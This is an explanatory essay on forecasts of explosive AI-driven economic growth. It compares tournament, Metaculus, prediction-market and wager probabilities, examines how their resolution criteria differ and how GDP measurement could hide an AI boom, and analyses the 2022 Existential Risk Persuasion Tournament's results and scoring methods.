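# Forecasts of explosive economic growth: what tournaments, Metaculus and prediction markets say, and how to read them

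## What explosive growth is and who forecasts it

Explosive economic growth is growth in output about ten times faster than today's. Most work on the subject sets the threshold at 30 percent a year, and some sets it at 15 percent. The world economy has not come near either rate in any recorded year. Interest in the idea comes mostly from artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could do nearly all the work people now do, several standard models of economic growth imply that output would start doubling every few years. Some forecasters put the chance of explosive growth at a few percent, while others put it near even odds.

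Output here means real output, which is everything an economy produces in a year, weighted by price and adjusted for inflation. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures it for one country, and gross world product (GWP) measures it for the world. Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate soon lead to large differences in output. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

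| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.8 |

An economy growing 3 percent a year doubles a little more than three times in an 80-year lifetime, while one growing 30 percent a year doubles three times in eight years.

### The growth record

In the annual figures, which start in 1961, world output grew fastest in 1964, by about 6.6 percent. Growth of 15 percent in a year would more than double that record. The 1964 figure combines a 4.4 percent rise in output per person, from the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, with a 2.1 percent rise in population, from its *Population Growth for World*. Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* also gives 6.6 percent as the highest value since 1961, and a fall of 2.8 percent as the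 lowest.

Economic growth is currently ordinary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and in October 2026 forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF said an AI boom was offsetting the damage from more expensive oil and gas. U.S. output has grown by an average of about 3.1 percent a year since 1950, based on figures in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, and the bureau puts 2025 growth at 2.1 percent. Quarterly headline figures need careful reading. The 4.3 percent reported for the third quarter of 2026 in the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is a three-month change scaled up to a yearly rate, and the rate for the previous quarter was 2.2 percent.

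Individual countries have grown faster than the world as a whole. In a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has occurred many times in East Asia, including in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). This was catch-up growth, in which poorer economies adopted technology that richer ones already had. These cases show that factories, ports and households can cope with growth of 10 percent a year. They are much weaker evidence about whether the technological frontier can advance that fast, because the world as a whole has no richer economy to adopt technology from.

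The U.S. economy also grew more than 15 percent a year for three years running. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, it grew 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, before growth slowed to 8.0 percent in 1944. Output rose 64 percent between 1940 and 1943. It had already regained its 1929 level in 1936, and each of the three years set a new high, so this was not a rebound from the Depression. By 1946, after the war ended, output was an eighth below its 1944 level. A large, rich economy has therefore grown 15 percent in a year under total mobilisation for war, but the world economy has never grown that fast. U.S. growth has never reached 30 percent in the official series, which goes back to 1930.

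### Where the 15 and 30 percent lines come from

The 30 percent threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far off "transformative AI" was. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined that term as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. She put the chance of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss probabilities that high, and for that purpose he defined explosive growth as anything above 30 percent a year. The threshold is a round multiple of current growth, and the growth models do not behave differently once growth reaches it.

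The 15 percent line comes from a looser definition of transformative AI (TAI) than Cotra's. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, and its follow-up survey counted as TAI any scenario in which world output in a year exceeds 115 percent of its previous peak. Probabilities of TAI under the two definitions therefore refer to different events. Sources also differ on how long the growth must last and whether recovery from a slump counts.

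### Why growth might explode, and why it might not

The case for explosive growth begins with long-run history. By Davidson's figures, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas matter here because any number of people can use the same one at once. Doubling the workers and machines therefore doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because output could pay for more AI workers much as it once fed more people. Some of them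 would produce goods and others would do research, which would raise output again.

How strong does the loop have to be? Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, write output as

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where A is the level of technology and K the stock of capital, which now includes the AI workers. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find. Call r the strength of the link from research effort to technology. Growth then keeps accelerating whenever r + β is greater than 1. The best available estimate of r for the American economy is about 0.32, so β need only exceed 0.68. In plainer terms, if doubling all the machines raised output by a little more than 60 percent with technology held fixed, the loop would speed up, even with ideas getting harder to find.

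They also show that explosive growth could come without technological progress if AI workers were cheap enough to build. Using a common estimate of the human brain's computing power and hardware prices of the time, they calculate that each AI worker would need about 15,000 dollars of computing hardware. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate of saving, grows by more than 30 percent a year simply by adding workers. The calculation relies on the large assumptions that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI workers are as productive as the average American worker.

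Many economists doubt all this, mainly because of bottlenecks. Clancy uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which progress requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped, so the slowest task sets the pace. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers retrain for the other half, progress becomes twice as fast, but that is a one-time gain. If machines take over another 1 percent of tasks every year while each task also gets 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent, about the rate that electrification, industrial chemistry and the computer delivered in the twentieth century. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes complete or much faster than it has ever been. Governments may also restrict AI, firms may need years to reorganise around it, and physical processes limit the speed of mining and laboratory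 experiments. Davidson also takes seriously the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of an explosion in American data on wages, productivity and capital. Five of his seven tests pointed against an explosion, and the other two showed a trend so slow that it would reach explosive growth only around 2100. But his data ended in 2014, so his results are little evidence about the effects of the AI systems of 2026.

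Besiroglu replies to Clancy that a bottleneck slows growth without stopping it. If AI could do 75 percent of tasks, he estimates, ten times as many digital workers would achieve what doubling every human input does now, and chip factories could supply a tenfold increase quickly. For the bottleneck to hold, he argues, about a quarter of all tasks would have to resist automation, and automating the rest would have to take about a century. Clancy responds that people could have multiplied earlier machines in the same way, yet the growth rate did not change. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think this would generally require lasting global coordination despite strong incentives to defect. Much of the disagreement is about how much work AI will leave to people and how quickly it will take over the rest. Growth theory cannot settle either question,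 which is one reason to ask forecasters.

### The analysts' own probabilities

Davidson's report was already a year old when the XPT opened in June 2022, so forecasters there could consult it. The report gives two probabilities for explosive growth this century. The conclusion puts it above 10 percent, the product of two deliberately low bounds: more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than a third that growth then explodes. An appendix gives Davidson's actual estimate, about 30 percent by 2100. He puts 45 percent on AI able to do any remote job by 2080. Given such AI, he puts 80 percent on a strong tendency towards explosive growth and 75 percent on no unforeseen bottleneck preventing it, which multiply to 60 percent. Multiplying that by the 45 percent gives 27 percent, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about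 28. Davidson adds that the 60 percent may be too low, and that he would have said about 75 had he judged it directly.

By the end of 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu had also put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, though they warned against high confidence in that number. They cite Davidson's 30 percent as if it were conditional on the arrival of advanced AI, but his figure on that condition is 60 percent. This mistake is easy to make and halves the number, so it is worth checking what assumptions lie behind any probability in this field.

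In their debate, Besiroglu gives explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gives it 10 to 20 percent. Both figures assume AI that can do the vast majority of human tasks, and both refer to at least tenfold growth sustained for a decade. Besiroglu thought such AI was about 80 percent likely this century. Multiplying his two probabilities gives 52 percent, in line with the even odds in the review he wrote with Erdil.

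Economists in general have been far more cautious. In the survey of long-run growth that Davidson found most comprehensive, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100, and the mean estimate was 2.1 percent. Davidson infers that they would have given explosive growth a probability of well under 1 percent. That may be right, but the survey didn't ask about explosive growth. It asked about average growth over a century, which one explosive decade near the end might not raise very much. The organisers also supplied growth data for the twentieth century only, with no mention of advanced AI.

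### The kinds of forecast

More recent forecasts put the question directly, and they come from six kinds of source.

- In a **forecasting tournament**, such as the XPT, organisers recruit a fixed group of people, often including superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments), and have them forecast, exchange arguments and revise over weeks or months.
- An **expert survey** collects answers from people whom the organisers picked for their knowledge of the subject, usually without any later reward for being right.
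- On a **forecasting platform**, of which Metaculus is the main one here, anyone can enter a probability and change it at any time, and the site combines the entries into a single community prediction.
- A **play-money market** lets users buy and sell shares in an outcome with points, so that the price of a share works as a rough probability.
- In a **real-money market** a mistake costs cash, which gives traders a reason to be careful but also a reason to stay away from questions that would lock up their money for decades.
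- A **public wager** commits two named people to stated odds, and those odds set a limit on what each of them can sincerely believe.

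## Check what the question asks: threshold, measure and deadline

Each of these sources gives a probability for a written question, and questions that sound alike can describe very different events. It is safest to read the full resolution text, which sets out what counts as a yes, before comparing probabilities. The threshold usually matters most, so it is the place to start.

### Threshold, place and population

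Most questions set the threshold between 6 and 30 percent growth a year, but one on Manifold, a large play-money market, sets it at 10,000 percent. Raising the threshold can only lower the probability, by an amount that depends on what a forecaster expects once growth takes off. In undated readings for growth before 2035, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* stood at 25 percent with 44 traders, and its *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* stood at 14 percent with 14 traders. Together, these prices imply that if growth passes 30 percent by then, output will more likely than not multiply a hundredfold within a year. That is an odd implication, and a price set by 14 traders deserves little weight.

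Fast growth in "any country" is an easier bar than fast growth in "the world". World growth is an average over countries, so if the world grows 15 percent, at least one country must grow that fast too, but one country can do so without the world matching it. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* needs only one success among all countries with more than two million people and a score above 0.80 on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of health, schooling and income. Ireland's official GDP rose by about 25 percent in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there on paper, although the market's author wrote that no developed country had ever grown so fast. The words "due to AI" rule out such cases, but they also require someone to judge what caused a boom. A question about one named country, such as the United States, is not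 necessarily easier or harder than one about the world, since that country could grow faster or slower than the world.

Growth per person is a slightly stricter test than total growth while population is rising. If population grows 1 percent a year, 15 percent growth per person takes about 16 percent in total. In unusual cases, the two measures can move in opposite directions. A disaster that killed a fifth of the population and cut output by 5 percent would raise output per person by 19 percent. If official statisticians one day counted AI systems as people, a boom in AI workers could lower measured output per person. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a wager on U.S. output per person between the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others, specifies that only humans count as people.

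### One year, ten years or a doubling

Some questions concern growth in a single year and others concern growth over a longer period. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is of the second kind. Ten years of 7 percent growth would meet its threshold and nearly double world output, which would be extraordinary, but no single year would be explosive. One year at 30 percent followed by nine at 3 percent would include an explosive year but miss the threshold, because the average is only 5.4 percent. An explosive year and a high ten-year average can each occur without the other, so a probability for one is weak evidence about the other.

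A doubling within four years is a tougher standard. The Metaculus user WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, set 2050 as the deadline for it. The average growth it requires is

$$2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 0.189$$

or 18.9 percent a year. At least one of the four years must reach the average, so every such doubling contains a year of at least 18.9 percent growth. Slumps aside, its probability therefore cannot exceed that of a 15 percent year. It could be a good deal lower, because four years at 15 percent raise output by only 75 percent. Even the American war boom fell short: on the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, output rose 78 percent between 1939 and 1943. Between a four-year doubling and a single 30 percent year there is no fixed order. Steady growth of 19 percent gives the doubling without the 30 percent year, and a one-year spurt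 gives the opposite.

Other questions are about the order of events. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) is about whether output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. In an undated reading, 221 forecasters put the chance at 57 percent. That figure mostly reflects how abrupt they think a take-off would be, so it should not be used as the chance of explosive growth by some date.

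### The peak rule

Suppose world output falls 15 percent and then grows 20 percent. The second year passes a "15 percent growth" rule, yet output is only 2 percent above its old peak, since 0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02. The peak rule removes such cases by comparing each year with the best earlier year. After a fall of a fraction d, growth g passes a 15 percent peak rule only if

$$(1-d)(1+g) > 1.15$$

After a 15 percent fall, output would have to grow more than 35 percent in a year.

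Such rebounds have happened. The U.S. economy grew 12.9 percent in 1936, according to official figures in DBnomics' *[A191RL-A] Gross domestic product (line 1)*, but that only returned it to its 1929 level. The World Bank (2026) calls the 2020 global recession the deepest since 1960 and the recovery from it the strongest, yet world output fell by only about 3 percent that year. A worse pandemic or a large war could lead to a double-digit rebound without any new technology, so rebounds are worth excluding from a question that runs to 2100.

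The XPT did exclude it. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the XPT's growth question used the same 115 percent test as the follow-up survey's definition of TAI. Only full earlier years count towards the peak in that test. Moll and MacAskill's bet applies the peak rule to quarters, so output per person must be at least 15 percent above the best quarter from a year or more earlier. That is a little easier to pass, because a burst of growth from one summer to the next can reach 15 percent over four quarters, while calendar-year averages spread it across two years.

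A few questions also resolve yes if output falls sharply. In mid-2025 Manifold listed a 54 percent chance that world output would "rise or fall" by at least 10 percent in one of the next 15 years. A depression would be enough for a yes, so the 54 percent is a poor guide to the chance of a boom.

### Deadlines and conditions

A later deadline can only raise the probability. "Before 2043" normally means that 2042 is the last eligible year. Growth figures are published after the period they cover, so it matters whether the deadline applies to the growth or to the publication of the figures. In the Moll–MacAskill bet, growth in the last quarter of 2033 counts, even though the figure for it will not appear until early 2034.

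Conditional questions give higher numbers because they assume away one of the main doubts. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) stood at 58 percent in an undated reading with 174 forecasters, for a year of at least 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one takes two more numbers:

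$$P(G) = P(A)\,P(G \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(G \mid \text{not } A)$$

where G is explosive growth by the deadline and A is the arrival of AGI by then. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in time, and explosive growth without it is out of the question, 58 percent becomes 29. Even that is generous, because a 15-year window that opens with AGI can run well past the deadline.

The length of the window explains some apparent contradictions. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI*, 25 forecasters gave a median of about 9 percent for average annual world growth, though this reading is also undated. That seems low beside a 58 percent chance of a year with 30 percent growth, but both could be right if the boom tends to start slowly. The definition of "AGI" also varies between questions. The XPT's follow-up survey defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or any AI that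 transforms the world as profoundly. A forecaster thinking of a weaker system should give a higher chance that it arrives and a lower chance that growth explodes once it does.

### Ordering rules

Some of these comparisons hold whatever anyone believes about AI. Write P(g, T) for the probability that, by year T, some year's output exceeds its earlier peak by more than g. Then

$$P(g_2, T_1) \le P(g_1, T_2) \quad \text{whenever } g_2 \ge g_1 \text{ and } T_1 \le T_2$$

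Growth can never be more likely to reach a higher threshold by an earlier deadline than a lower threshold by a later one. If the higher threshold has the later deadline, logic alone doesn't determine which is more likely. Other rules follow from the definitions above, if everything they don't mention is held equal.

| The probability of this | cannot exceed the probability of this |
|---|---|
| A year above 30 percent | A year above 15 percent |
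| A 15 percent year by 2043 | A 15 percent year by 2100 |
| Output 15 percent above its earlier peak | Output 15 percent above the previous year |
| Output doubling within four years | A year of 18.9 percent growth on the year before |
| The world growing 15 percent | At least one country growing 15 percent |
| AGI and explosive growth both by 2100 | Explosive growth by 2100 |

Manifold's prices for a year of 30 percent growth rise as the deadline gets later, as they should. Manifold had 3 percent before 2027 and 25 percent before 2035, while another Manifold page, with 30 traders, showed 36 percent before 2040 and 45 percent before 2043. All four prices are undated. The last two did not offer a riskless profit, although one trader called them an arbitrage opportunity. Buying "no" for 2040 and "yes" for 2043 guarantees that at least one bet pays 100, but the two bets cost 64 and 45, or 109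 together. The profit would be riskless only if the later deadline had the lower price.

The same site's prices are inconsistent across thresholds. The mid-2025 listing gave a 28 percent chance of growth above 21 percent by the end of the century. That is lower than the 45 percent for growth above 30 percent before 2043 and the 35 percent for growth above 10,000 percent before 2100, though either outcome would also satisfy the 21 percent threshold. These prices cannot all be right, but they come from different days and different small groups of traders, so no single trader need have been confused.

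Inconsistent medians are harder to explain when they come from a single group. In the XPT's follow-up survey, 23 domain experts gave a median of 15 percent for TAI by 2070. Their median was only 5 percent for a year with output more than 15 percent above its previous peak by 2100, which is the same event with a later deadline. If every expert had given the later deadline at least as high a probability, its median would have been at least as high too, so at least some of them can't have treated the two questions as the same event. The inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong, but it does mean that neither should be used in a calculation as if it were accurate to the nearest percentage point.

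### Would GDP register an AI boom?

Nearly all these questions depend on official output figures, and an AI boom might be hard to see in them. Real growth is a weighted average. In the notation of Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*,

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i$$

where g_i is the growth in the quantity of good i and σ_i is that good's share of spending. A free chatbot has no share of spending, so however fast its use grows, it adds nothing directly. AI services that a law firm buys count only through the legal work that the firm sells. And if a paid service gets better at the same price, output rises only to the extent that statisticians treat the improvement as a price cut.

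Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much this could hide. U.S. spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94 percent a year. They therefore put growth in quality-adjusted AI production above 2,000 percent a year. Official price indexes rarely fall that fast, and even a drop of 20 to 30 percent a year is an outlier. Brookings also notes that agencies often value a firm's own AI systems at what they cost to build, so recorded output stays flat if a system becomes twice as useful at the same cost.

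The choice of price index alone could decide how a question resolves. U.S. statisticians calculate growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, then take the geometric mean. Suppose people spend 1 percent of their money on AI services in both years and nothing else changes. If the statisticians judge that the price of AI of a given quality fell by a quarter, measured growth is 0.3 percent. If they judge that it fell by 95 percent, so that people received twenty times as much, measured growth is 9.6 percent, close to a 10 percent threshold.

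For now, the hidden growth is too small to bring growth up to these thresholds. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound, which assumes that every improvement passes fully into final output, adds 2 percentage points to U.S. growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, bringing the 2025 figure to about 6 percent. They expect the problem to get worse if AI begins to replace workers rather than help them. AI would then compete with human labor on price, so its price might stop collapsing, and growth that the statistics had missed could suddenly appear in them.

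Better data would not answer Trammell's objection, which is that the spending shares themselves shift as people get richer. In his example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity grows 1 percent a year. Once people have plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1 percent, even though everyone has as much food as before and music as well. AI that kept inventing new goods could hold down measured growth in the same way while production of every older good grew explosively.

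He thinks full automation is probable, and that its natural result would be growth far above 30 percent. Even so, he gives only even odds that growth will ever peak at more than ten times today's rate. One chance in three goes to a permanent bottleneck, such as land or the human touch. If there is none, he still leaves a one-in-four chance that measured growth stays below that level, partly because nobody knows how spending would shift in such a world:

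$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So a low probability on an official-GDP question does not by itself show that a forecaster expects little from AI.

A question could instead refer to output "conceptually", as an ideal statistician would measure it. That would deal with free products and poor price data, and it should raise the probability somewhat. But someone would have to decide what the ideal figure was. On Trammell's argument there may be no such figure, because a coherent measure of real output requires everyone to have the same tastes and to divide their spending in the same proportions at every income. Official figures have the advantage that both sides of a bet can look them up.

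### Revisions, lost series and absent judges

First, the figures must be real, meaning adjusted for inflation. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2025), a World Bank series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, is in current dollars. It rose 14 percent in 2021, within a percentage point of the 15 percent threshold, but that rise partly reflects inflation and the rebound from 2020.

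Data revisions are a smaller worry. In FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), the figure for 2024 is 111.67 trillion dollars, revised from 110.98 trillion. The figure for 2023 also rose, so growth between the two years changed only from 3.97 to 4.03 percent. Changes in the rules for calculating GDP could matter more. An earlier revision of the international rules reclassified research spending as investment, and Coyle and Poquiz describe how the 2025 edition recognises AI as a transformative technology. Several more editions will probably appear before a question that runs to 2100 is resolved.

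The terms of the Moll–MacAskill bet are unusually careful on these points. The bet uses one official series and settles as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter. If growth falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the third official estimate, and later revisions cannot reopen the result. If the agency abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides. Manifold's markets on 30 percent growth have looser terms. They allow figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the UN or another "highly credible institution", and the creator may reject any source he finds unreliable. That flexibility would help if a series disappeared, but traders must also forecast one person's judgement.

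One comment under the 2043 market predicts that growth above 30 percent would be the end of humankind. A trader who believes that has little reason to buy "yes", however likely the growth, because nobody would be left to publish the figure or pay out. Prices in such markets therefore tend to reflect the chance of explosive growth that people survive and record, rather than the chance of explosive growth overall. Forecasters who expect AI to be both powerful and deadly may likewise give a lower number than their view of the technology would suggest.

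### The American growth record that was not one

All these checks apply to Metaculus' *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, where 149 forecasters gave a 20 percent chance, in an undated reading, of a new record before 2030. The resolution text, reproduced in Manifold's question of the same name, puts the record at 8.7 percent, in 1950. The official series has seven faster years: 1934, 1935, 1936 and every year from 1940 to 1943. The record is 18.9 percent, in 1942, and 1950 is only the fastest year since the Second World War. Someone who knew this history but read only the title would conclude that forecasters saw a 20 percent chance of growth above 18.9 percent before 2030, when the question's threshold is less than half that.

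The measure also changed. Originally, one quarter of growth above an annualised rate of 13.4 percent was enough, but an edit in February 2019 required growth over a full year instead. In the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns, U.S. output grew at an annualised rate of more than 30 percent. Under the old wording, that rebound would have resolved the question yes.

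The ordering rules can be used to check which threshold the forecasters had in mind. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest level of annual GDP growth* (2020), 67 forecasters gave probability distributions for the fastest year of U.S. growth before 2030. These forecasts are also undated. They put a 25 percent chance on growth above 7.3 percent and a 4.3 percent chance on growth above 30 percent. The chance of growth above 8.7 percent should therefore be between 4.3 and 25 percent, most likely near the top of that range, and the 20 percent forecast fits. Most of the forecasters who gave it seem to have read beyond the question's title.

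## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: growth above 15 percent by 2100

The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 2.75 percent chance that world output would exceed its earlier peak by more than 15 percent in at least one year up to 2100. The median AI expert gave 25 percent, but only five AI experts answered. When the organisers asked the question again over the following winter, 23 AI experts answered, and their median was 5 percent.

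### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 and grew out of research by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered superforecasting. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, 169 people took part: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's other summaries swap the two numbers. One, by Hadshar, gives 80 superforecasters in the text but lists forecasts from 88 in a table, so the swapped version must be wrong.

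In their recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers sought people who had studied existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), formally or informally. They asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy. Economic growth was a side issue. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, counts 59 questions, so someone who spent three hours a week for 16 weeks had less than 50 minutes per question, including reading and debate. One participant later recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics.

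Clancy describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. In the last stage, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Each team also used a shared wiki to record the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement.

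The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive drew closer together, while the AI experts' estimates spread further apart. Some participants who commented under the announcement blamed the format. One had waited more than a week for most replies and remembered the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The final medians are therefore probably close to what participants would have said at the start, and they are not a conclusion the two sides reached together.

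### Paying for a forecast about 2100

Tournaments usually pay forecasters by a rule that makes honesty the best policy. Under the common Brier rule, someone who forecasts a probability p receives a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes that the chance is q expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is smallest when p equals q, so shading the forecast in either direction costs money on average.

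The rule needs x, and for the growth question x may not be known until 2101, when statisticians publish the figures for 2100. Most of the participants will be dead by then, and a prize of 1,000 dollars paid to their heirs after 78 years is worth only about 100 dollars today at 3 percent interest. An early boom would settle the question as a "yes" at once, but a sceptic can't be proved right until the century is over. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

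The organisers used ordinary accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they instead paid for persuasive written rationales and used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. The closer those predictions came to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the score. The organisers could calculate these scores as soon as the tournament closed, without waiting until 2100.

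Guessing other people's answers may help forecasters find the truth, because if they expect the others to reason carefully, the best way to predict the others' answer is to work out the right one. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that this happens. The study randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to an ordinary scoring rule, on questions with outcomes that could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

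Reciprocal scoring works less well when a group's opinion is well known and possibly wrong. Suppose a participant privately puts growth above 15 percent at 20 percent, but knows that superforecasters are sceptical of such growth. The best prediction of their median is still about 3 percent. The scoring rewards that prediction and ignores the private 20 percent, so the participant has little financial reason to think harder about it. It can also reward participants for knowing the people they are predicting. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle of people who have discussed forecasts with each other for years. They earned higher reciprocal scores than experts in the XPT, but Hadshar notes that the advantage came entirely from predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

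In the published paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were. If that is right, the substitutes did only part of the job of real scoring, and a question about 2100 is where the shortfall should be largest. Real scoring has barely begun: by mid-2025 the institute had outcomes for only 38 questions, none of them about growth, and the next batch resolves in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

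### The question and the answers

The organisers asked participants whether, by 2100, world real GDP in a year would "ever exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". They asked this twice, in the tournament and in a follow-up survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Participants answered the survey without discussion and were not paid for accuracy. In the survey, the organisers also asked for the probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2070, which is the same event with an earlier deadline.

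Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians below. The number of people is in brackets, and the tournament column covers only those who went on to answer the survey.

| Group | Tournament: growth above 15 percent by 2100 | Survey: the same question | Survey: TAI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75 percent (34) | 3 percent (78) | 3.75 percent (78) |
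| All experts | 16.9 percent (10) | 10 percent (58) | 16 percent (58) |
| Domain experts (AI) | 25 percent (5) | 5 percent (23) | 15 percent (23) |

Among everyone who answered the question in the tournament, whether or not they took the survey, the superforecasters' median was again 2.75 percent and the experts' was 19 percent. "All experts" includes specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and existential risk in general, so five of the ten experts in the tournament column are the AI specialists in the row below.

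These samples are small by the standards of the tournament, in which 88 superforecasters and 29 domain experts forecast the risk of human extinction from AI. Clancy calls the XPT's forecasts of biological disasters the gold standard, partly because so many people with good track records made them after hearing from experts. That praise doesn't apply to the experts' growth forecasts, because a few people could have shifted them.

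The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38 percent, and the median domain expert put it at 3 percent, so fear of extinction probably did little to lower their growth forecasts. Superforecasters also thought it about 75 percent likely that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, so doubt that AGI will ever arrive doesn't explain their growth forecast either.

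Much higher probabilities of TAI are also attributed to the tournament. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, put the participants' forecasts of AI spending and algorithmic progress into a model built by Epoch AI. The model estimates how much computing power TAI would take, by extrapolating the gains that AI systems have made as they grew, and then calculates when somebody could afford it. It gave a 53 percent chance of TAI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 percent with the experts', while the same groups' direct forecasts were 3.75 and 16 percent. The participants supplied only some of the inputs, and Hadshar thinks they would have rejected the model's assumptions. The model also defines TAI differently, as an AI system that matches people at some economically transformative task. Such a system could exist for years before world output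 grew by more than 15 percent in a year, if it ever did.

### Do AI experts expect explosive growth?

In the tournament, AI experts put the probability of explosive growth at 25 percent, about nine times the superforecasters' 2.75 percent. The gap was smaller in the survey, where the experts' 5 percent was less than twice the superforecasters' 3 percent.

Five answers are too few to show which of those descriptions is right. The median of five answers is just the third highest. Even if the five people had been a random sample of AI experts, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that the median for all AI experts lay outside the range of the five answers. With 23 people, an interval of similar reliability runs from the seventh-lowest answer to the seventh-highest, which is better but still wide. Neither group was a random sample. A reader's comment under the institute's announcement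 gives the drop-out rates as 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, so only about half the experts stayed to the end, and they were unusually committed.

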